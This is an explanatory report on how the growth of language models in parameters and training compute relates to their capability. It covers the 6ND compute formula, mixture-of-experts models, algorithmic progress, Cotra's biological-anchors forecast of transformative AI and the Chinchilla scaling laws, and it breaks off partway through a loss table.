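# Does the growth of AI models in size and training compute match their gains in capability?

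## Model size, training compute and what it means for them to match capability

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text and, in doing so, become able to answer questions, write software and work through problems. Since 2018 they have grown from about a hundred million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to several trillion, by outside estimates. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

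Whether growth in size and training compute explains AI models' past gains in capability also matters for forecasts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the biological-anchors model, which uses the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. She used that term for AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Checking either the past record or the forecast requires distinguishing a model's number of parameters from the computation used to train it, because "bigger" can refer to either and the two often grow at different rates.

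### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A model's size is the number of parameters it has. The model is a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and nearly all of its parameters are weights, the strengths of those connections. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

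The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the text and the method of splitting it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

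Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of real numbers as computers store them. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Under the convention in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, this total includes only the training of a system's final version, not the developer's failed runs or preliminary experiments.

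For most language models a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP. The backward pass calculates how the error would change with each parameter and with each intermediate value in the network. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so together they add four FLOP.

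GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's own figure for GPT-3 is 3.14 × 10²³, because the exact parameter count is 174.6 billion. The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to those before it. This was less than 10% of the total for GPT-3 and its contemporaries. The omitted share grows with the length of text a model reads at once, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 and reaches a million for some current models, so the formula is less accurate for training on long documents.

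Regulators use the same arithmetic. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the same figure 6ND gives.

Many developers publish neither N nor D. Outsiders can then estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in training, typically 30–50% on large clusters. The results are rough. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives its database entries 90% confidence bands of a factor of three either way for the best-documented models and a factor of about 31 for the speculative ones, including GPT-4. For some models, Epoch AI infers a plausible training compute from benchmark scores. It warns users to exclude those entries from any study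 of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

### How size and compute come apart

Training compute depends on the product of parameter count and training tokens, so it can rise while model size stays the same. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists two models with 8 billion parameters each. Training one on 1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, while training the other on 15 trillion took 7.2 × 10²³, fifteen times as much. The study also lists a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters that trained on 36 trillion tokens. It took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3, with about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

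A model can also be smaller without using less training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives figures for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion, but Chinchilla was trained on about four times as many tokens, so their training compute differs by no more than 4%.

Mixture-of-experts models loosen the connection further. In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers hold many parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes how a small learned component called a router scores all the experts for each token and sends the token to the top few, say 4 out of 128. The next token may go to a different four, so a batch of text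 can use all the experts. Such a model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters and its active parameters, which are the ones that any one token uses. In 6ND, N is the number of active parameters.

Total size can then grow at almost no cost in compute. In an experiment for *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a dense model had 998 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. Its mixture-of-experts counterpart kept the same active count and the same number of tokens but held 8.5 billion parameters in total. By 6ND both took about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. (The router adds a little work that the formula ignores.)

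A larger model can take less compute to train than a smaller one. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese research project, describes a dense model of 8.6 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model of 32.1 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active. Both trained on 10.5 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model took less than half as much compute, though it has nearly four times as many parameters.

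The table compares these two with GPT-3, the small Qwen3 model and two large Chinese mixture-of-experts models from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The last column is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
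| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4, dense | 8.6 billion | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4, mixture of experts | 32.1 billion | 3.8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

MiniMax-M2 has about 30% more total parameters than GPT-3 but one-eighteenth as many active parameters, and its training used five and a half times as much compute. A plot of "model size" against progress can slope up or down depending on which of these measures it uses.

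Inactive parameters still contribute something, although 6ND does not count them. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that at every compute budget tested, models that activated a smaller share of their parameters reached a lower prediction error, provided their total size grew to match. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in separate training runs.

### Pretraining, post-training and use

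The figures so far cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast body of general text. OpenAI's 2020 work on GPT-3 involved no further training. Current models go through a second stage, post-training. Developers first train the model on chosen examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. For DeepSeek-V4, the company put separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields through both steps, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

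Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. For each generated token, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two FLOP per parameter for the forward pass that writes it, two for a forward pass through a reference copy of the model used for comparison, and six for the update. The total is about ten, against six in pretraining. Multiplying 6N by the number of pretraining tokens leaves out all of this compute. Sources differ on whether to include it. Epoch AI's database lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends counting by default all computation that contributes directly to updating the deployed model's parameters.

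Neither model size nor training compute includes inference, the computation done when a model is used. Generating text requires only forward passes, which take about two FLOP per active parameter per token, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for GPT-3. A reasoning model may generate thousands of intermediate tokens before it answers. The user pays for these tokens, and they often improve the answer, but they don't change the model's parameters or training compute. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, gets results comparable to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to use more tokens for reasoning, but it still trails on knowledge tests and the hardest agentic tasks.

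In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from compute used when models run, and less from model size alone. They add that more pretraining compute still helps. Erben and colleagues go further and describe the correlation between pretraining compute and capability as weaker than it used to be.

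### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers also learn to get more from each FLOP. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Its sources include better network designs, better training procedures and, in most estimates, better data.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose pretrained version roughly matches that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding on DeepSeek's own evaluations. The newer model has a third as many total parameters and activates at most 16 billion of them. It was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so the 6ND estimate of its training compute is at most 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half that of the earlier model. DeepSeek partly credits better training data.

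In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a leading model two years later uses 25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, it halves three times in those two years, so each FLOP achieves what eight did before. The later model's effective compute, measured against the first year, is therefore 8 × 25 × 10²⁴, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 200 times the first model's, although its training compute is 25 times as large.

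The second number is much less certain than the first. Ho and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. At 22 months, efficiency roughly doubles over two years and effective compute grows about 53-fold; at 2 months, efficiency grows 4,096-fold and effective compute about 100,000-fold. Researchers also infer efficiency gains from performance. If they infer them from the same capability scores they hope to explain, effective compute will match capability by construction, so the comparison is informative only when the efficiency estimate comes from other data.

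### Three ways to be consistent

With these quantities defined, "is the growth of models consistent with their progress?" turns out to contain at least three questions.

Testing whether capability rises at the rate predicted from the inputs requires a rule for converting inputs into capability, because the two are measured in different units. One such rule is a scaling law, an empirical formula that links prediction error to parameters, data and compute. Epoch AI reports that training compute is growing fivefold a year, and that the leading score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Exponential growth in compute is compatible with linear growth in the score if every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. That assumption has to be tested, and methods were also improving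 over the same period.

To check whether inputs are growing at the rate a forecast assumed, we need only records of compute, spending and chip prices, and a clear statement from the forecaster of whether the assumption was about training compute or effective compute. We don't need to measure capability.

A forecast that ties an ability to an amount of training compute or a number of parameters implies that every model that reaches that level will have the ability. Growth rates can't show whether this is true, so checking it requires looking at what particular models can do. It also requires deciding how to measure size, since a model like MiniMax-M2 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and either the total or the active number could be counted.

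A forecast can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a forecast might assume that training compute triples every year and that a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can do most office work. Compute might triple every year, and capability might rise smoothly with it, but models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP might still be unable to do the work. The forecast would then be right about the growth in compute and wrong about how much compute the work requires. Errors can also cancel. If compute grew faster than assumed but the work also required more compute than assumed, the predicted date could still be right, and a reader who checked only the date would miss both errors.

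## What the biological-anchors model projects

The biological-anchors model combines an estimate of the training compute that transformative AI requires with a projection of when a developer could afford that much. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, derived the requirement from biology and projected spending, hardware prices and algorithms separately. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI.)

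Cotra estimated the year in which someone could afford to train a single transformative model. This would be a network of the same general kind as GPT-3, whose many copies would together make economic growth about ten times faster. The world economy, which now doubles roughly every 25 years, would then double every two and a half. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra gave reasons why the true date could be earlier or later than this estimate. It could be earlier because several specialised systems might transform the economy before any single model could. It could be later because developers might be able to pay for the compute but still lack the data or simulated environments to train on.

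Forecasts of this kind go back to the 1990s, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain cost about $1,000 or $10,000. They mostly predicted dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that these dates were too early because the forecasts left out the cost of finding the program that such a computer should run. Her model includes this as the cost of training. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the September 2020 post announcing the work, that its particular estimates were "very much in flux".

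### From the brain to a parameter count

The first number is the speed of a computer that could run the human brain's "software" in real time, if anyone had that software. Cotra based this number on a study by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse passes on a signal about once a second, and reproducing what it does with one signal takes perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP. The central estimate is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

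Synapses outnumber neurons about a thousand to one, so the processing that neurons do themselves would dominate the total only if simulating a neuron took over a thousand times as much computation as simulating a synapse. Critics of the estimate usually reply that the brain is mysterious and probably does more computation than anyone has noticed. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of extra computation and found most of them implausible. Cotra's range still runs from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with a long tail above it.

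Cotra then adjusted the figure for an artificial network. A transformative model doesn't have to do everything a brain does, which she thought might reduce the figure tenfold. But engineers' products tend to be less efficient than evolution's, often by a factor of about a hundred. Cameras, for instance, are bulkier than eyes and cost more to make for the same resolution. Together, these adjustments give ten times the brain's figure, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second, which is three or four words for a reader. The unit allows for models that run faster than people. The net tenfold increase is Cotra's judgement, so she added two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation.

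Cotra estimated a transformative model's size from the computation it would use to run. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per input. She expected a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on 3 × 10¹⁴, about 1,700 times GPT-3's count and slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

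This ratio suits dense networks, and she noted that mixture-of-experts models depart from it. Her figure is about 190 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total number of parameters and about 6,000 times its number of active parameters.

### Training data and horizon length

Larger networks need more data. Cotra assumed that the number of data points grows as a power of the parameter count, which leads to this formula:

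Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points it needs, where K is a constant. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that one data point takes.

Cotra's central value for the exponent α was 0.8, which means that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points. She chose it by weighing conflicting evidence. Results in learning theory suggest an exponent of 1, meaning that data needs grow in proportion to parameters. The language-model experiments of Kaplan and colleagues implied 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which covered a wider variety of tasks, implied 1.39. Cotra gave more weight to Kaplan and colleagues because they looked at the data needed to reach a target level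 of performance. The other study looked at the data needed before a model can no longer overfit, which is less relevant to her question.

Since F and P rise together, the training compute required grows roughly as P^1.8. If the transformative model needs ten times as many FLOP per second as Cotra estimated, training it takes about 60 times as much compute.

Horizon length is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether the attempt went well. A language model gets feedback on every token, while a model playing the strategy game StarCraft may get feedback only after ten minutes, when the game is won or lost. Someone may spend an hour on a hard mathematics problem before checking the answer. In evolution, the test is whether an animal reproduces, which can take years. Cotra considered every value from one second to several years plausible and called horizon length her biggest source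 of uncertainty.

Cotra's argument for long horizons begins with how slowly networks learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet GPT-3 was far less useful than a human in almost any job involving language. A transformative model would have to learn new jobs or new areas of science about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that learns this well. She thought they would more likely use meta-learning, in which training produces a network with its own, better way of learning. Natural selection shaped human learning over generations that lasted months or years. Finding out which of two networks learns better might take a similar amount of experience.

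She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. Human raters can reward actions they expect to have good results later, much as parents praise children for doing homework. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them to make longer decisions. Some skills learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones, and the long-range part of a task might be easy to learn from a few examples.

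In one of her toy calculations, tasks come in ten lengths, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), each ten times the previous one. A fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. If the share is 80%, the average horizon length is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

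Cotra dealt with this uncertainty by defining short, medium and long horizons, each covering a thousandfold range. With medium horizons, the calculation from brain to requirement goes like this:

1. The brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Multiplying by ten gives F = 10¹⁶.
2. Dividing F by about 30 gives P = 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
3. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points.
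4. A typical medium horizon is 8.8 hours, so H ≈ 32,000 seconds.
5. Training compute is 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra's median for medium horizons is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of this figure. She ran a simulation that drew each quantity from a probability distribution, and its medians differ from the product of the central values. Multiplying the central values gives about twice her median for long horizons and about 20 times her median for short ones.

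### The six anchors and their weights

The three horizon lengths account for three of the six anchors. The genome anchor uses the same formula and F, but replaces the brain-based parameter count with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might find something similarly compact. Cotra paired this with horizons of 1 to 32 years. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, because it would perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step instead of the usual 1 to 100.

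The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate training compute directly, without first estimating model size. For the lifetime anchor, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, from birth to about age 32, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this figure by 1,000, partly because existing systems needed far more experience than a person gets. She estimated that GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of experience, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, on about 10,000.

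To estimate the computation performed over the course of evolution, she assumed that the typical ancestor since the first neurons was a nematode, a tiny worm. If about 10²¹ of these worms were alive at any moment and each performed 10⁴ FLOP per second, they would have performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared.

Cotra then lowered the probability of requirements that companies could already afford. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. She reasoned that if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those above it, by smaller amounts as they approached 10²⁷, where the reduction ended. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor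 lost about 10%, and the others hardly changed.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% or 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
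| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% or 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Accounts of the draft differ on two of the weights. Epoch AI's 2022 summary lists 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, while other accounts list the reverse. The three neural-network anchors total 65% in both versions.

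Cotra told Filan that weighting the anchors was the most subjective part of the exercise and drew most of the criticism. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would prove right, while others thought anything less than evolution's total computation would probably fail. When she weighted all the anchors equally, the median date changed little, but the probabilities for the first five and ten years changed a good deal.

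### Three trends that bring the requirement within reach

All these requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, so effective compute, with 2020 as the reference year, has to reach them. Effective compute grows through algorithmic progress, cheaper hardware and higher spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra's reasoning on each.

Her main source on algorithmic progress was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown trained six leading open-source image-recognition models, released between 2012 and 2019, until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom. The best 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. Over those seven years, the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. They found a similar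 pace in an older field, software for scheduling and planning problems, where solution times on the same hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI than Hernandez and Brown had measured on narrow problems, with compute needs halving every two to three years. Those problems had clear benchmarks, and large groups of researchers could work on them directly. Researchers can't work directly on a transformative model because none exists to measure. Progress would have to come indirectly, from improvements to image or language models that happen to carry over, and might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra adjusted the halving time by judgement and said she had spent less time on this trend than on any other main part of her model. She also capped the total reduction in compute needs at between one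 and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

For hardware, Cotra assumed that the price of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years and levels off after roughly a millionfold improvement. Prices had been falling more slowly than that, but a faster trend had lasted much longer and survived several changes of technology. She also expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-off gain of about sixfold within five to ten years. She thought the hardware forecast was the one most likely to contain a mistake that an expert could point out, and she trusted it only for the years up to about 2040.

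Cotra projected that spending would grow fastest at first, with the most expensive training run costing $1 billion by 2025. That meant spending would double about every six months from 2020. For later years, she estimated how much an AI company could raise for a project it expected to be transformative. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to over $100 billion in cash and could borrow several times that. She concluded that by 2040 a company could spend $100 billion on the compute for a final training run, which meant doubling about every two years from 2025. Growth would then slow as spending approached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

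A rough calculation for 2040 combines these trends. Cotra took 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar as a slightly optimistic figure for 2020. If prices halve every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 256 times as much in 2040, or 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If algorithms improve at the same rate, effective compute is another 256 times higher, at about 7 × 10³² FLOP. That is well above the median requirement for short horizons, but it falls short of the genome median by a factor of about 5, the medium-horizon median by about 45 and the long-horizon median by about 150,000.

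### The projected dates

Each anchor covers many orders of magnitude, so Cotra calculated the probability for each year, averaged over the weighted anchors, that the compute required is no more than a developer could buy. Epoch AI reports the results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In her sensitivity analysis, she considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

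These dates depend heavily on the trends after 2025. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate similar trends. They expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put these forecasts and their forecasts of algorithmic progress into Cotra's model without changing its anchors, the median moved to about 2090.

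In 2020, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at roughly 15%, with a median of about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median to about 2040, partly because compute was cheaper than she had assumed. The newest chip in 2020 was already two to three times better per dollar than the one she had used, and large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price. Developers were also getting about half of a chip's peak speed in training, up from a third. Together these corrections amount to a factor of 6 to 14. Because effective compute in the model more than doubles every year, they would bring the date forward by only two or three years, so other changes in her thinking must explain the rest of the shift. She had also become less confident that anyone would do a $1 billion training run by 2025, since technology shares had fallen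 sharply.

### Predictions to check against the record

The table shows the trends as yearly growth rates. The rates for training compute and effective compute are products of the other rates. For spending after 2025, the lower rate uses the 2.5-year doubling time that Hadshar reports from Cotra's spreadsheet, and the higher rate uses the two-year doubling time in her text.

| Quantity | Assumption | Growth per year |
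|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run, 2020–2025 | Doubles every 6 months | 4-fold |
| Spending on the largest run, 2025–2040 | Doubles every 2 to 2.5 years | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| Training compute of the largest run, 2020–2025 | Spending × FLOP per dollar | 5.3-fold |
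| Training compute of the largest run, after 2025 | Spending × FLOP per dollar | 1.7- to 1.9-fold |
| Effective compute of the largest run, after 2025 | Training compute × algorithmic efficiency | 2.2- to 2.6-fold |

The projected growth in training compute therefore slows abruptly in 2025. Fivefold growth every year up to 2025 would agree with Cotra's model, but the same growth in 2026 and 2027 would be far above it. Comparisons of her figures with others also need to account for the length of training, because Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) treats longer training runs as a separate source of growth in compute, whereas Cotra had no term for them.

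Cotra's spending forecasts also give dated milestones, and the FLOP figures follow from her prices:

- **End of 2020:** someone has completed a training run costing at least $20 million.
- **End of 2021:** someone has completed one costing at least $80 million.
- **2025:** the largest run costs $1 billion. Five years of falling prices take 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar to 4 × 10¹⁷, so the run uses about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, leaving aside the one-off gain from specialised chips. Her conservative forecast of $300 million would buy 1.2 × 10²⁶.
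- **2026:** the largest run costs $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion and uses about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **2040:** a developer is willing to spend $100 billion on one run.

These forecasts cover the largest training run completed, including any that companies have kept secret. They also depend on which version of the biological-anchors model is being tested. Cotra's 2022 estimate for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nearly ten times the estimate in the 2020 version. A $1 billion run in 2025 would then use 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest run in 2026 would use about 7 × 10²⁷.

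There are fewer early tests of the model's compute requirements, but Cotra worked out one for meta-learning, at a scale far below that of a transformative model. She estimated the compute needed to train a model to master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3 billion parameters. Her formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Cotra thought this explained why nobody had managed it yet.

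### Karnofsky's reading of the model as a bound

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarised the biological-anchors model for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* in 2021. He then replied to sceptics in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the model but still found it useful.

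Karnofsky argued that Cotra's model may project transformative AI too late because it assumes a crude method. The model estimates the cost of training one enormous network by trial and error on the hardest tasks people do, and any cheaper route would bring transformative AI sooner. Researchers might find much more efficient ways to train, program some of the abilities directly or combine many specialised systems. Weaker AI might also earn enough money, or speed up research enough, to make the final step affordable earlier. Karnofsky considered the evolution anchor very conservative, because machine learning can improve a network much faster than natural selection can. Epoch AI similarly describes the date for training a single big model as a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI.

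The bound is soft because the model could also be too optimistic. Enough compute doesn't guarantee success, and developers may struggle to set up training that gives a model a huge number of attempts at tasks such as scientific research. Cotra expected the model to overstate the chances in the first few years and understate them more than 50 years out. Karnofsky thought the model was more likely to be too conservative overall, but kept his own estimates close to its results, which he rounded to more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

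The arrival of transformative AI in 2032 would count against the model if 2052 is its best guess, because that date would be 20 years too late, but not if 2052 is an upper bound. The upper bound would be in doubt if a developer reached the required effective compute, trained a model on suitable tasks and still failed to produce transformative AI. On Cotra's trends, effective compute doesn't reach the medium-horizon median until after 2040, so that test is decades away. Slower growth in spending, hardware or algorithms would be a problem for either reading, because it would delay the year when the compute becomes affordable. A slowdown like that could be visible in developers' records much sooner.

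## Training experiments on what more parameters and data buy

Researchers can measure how much size and data each contribute by training many models themselves. In a scaling experiment, they keep the network design and text source the same, vary the number of parameters and training tokens, and record how well each model predicts text. They then fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger models. This isolates the effects of size and data, whereas a company's newer model usually differs from its older one in size, data and method.

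Researchers call the prediction error the loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means this probability is typically about 14%. Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

### Two rules for spending compute

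Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Loss fell along a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. Increasing parameters or data alone brought diminishing returns.

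They also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. The best parameter count grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) report in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

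At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different rule. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and analysed the results in three ways:

- They compared the loss curves of all the runs and found which model size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50.
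- They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. The smallest models lacked capacity and the largest saw too little text, so the lowest loss lay in between. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49.
- They fitted a formula to the final losses, which gave an exponent of 0.46.

DeepMind's three estimates all imply that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. They also imply that the best model for the compute used to train Gopher would have 40 billion to 70 billion parameters instead of Gopher's 280 billion. To check this, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. These were the only two models compared at that scale, and Chinchilla also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters.

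### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the training runs.

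The original estimates were faulty. They implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio it used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed. Rounding in the published paper had made the fit worse. The corrected formula gives a best ratio of about 20:

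L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies it to a model with GPT-3's parameter and token counts, then to the same model with ten times the parameters or ten times the data. Either change multiplies training compute by ten. The losses are for DeepMind's mix of text, so they aren't GPT-3's actual losses.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
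|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's size and data | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
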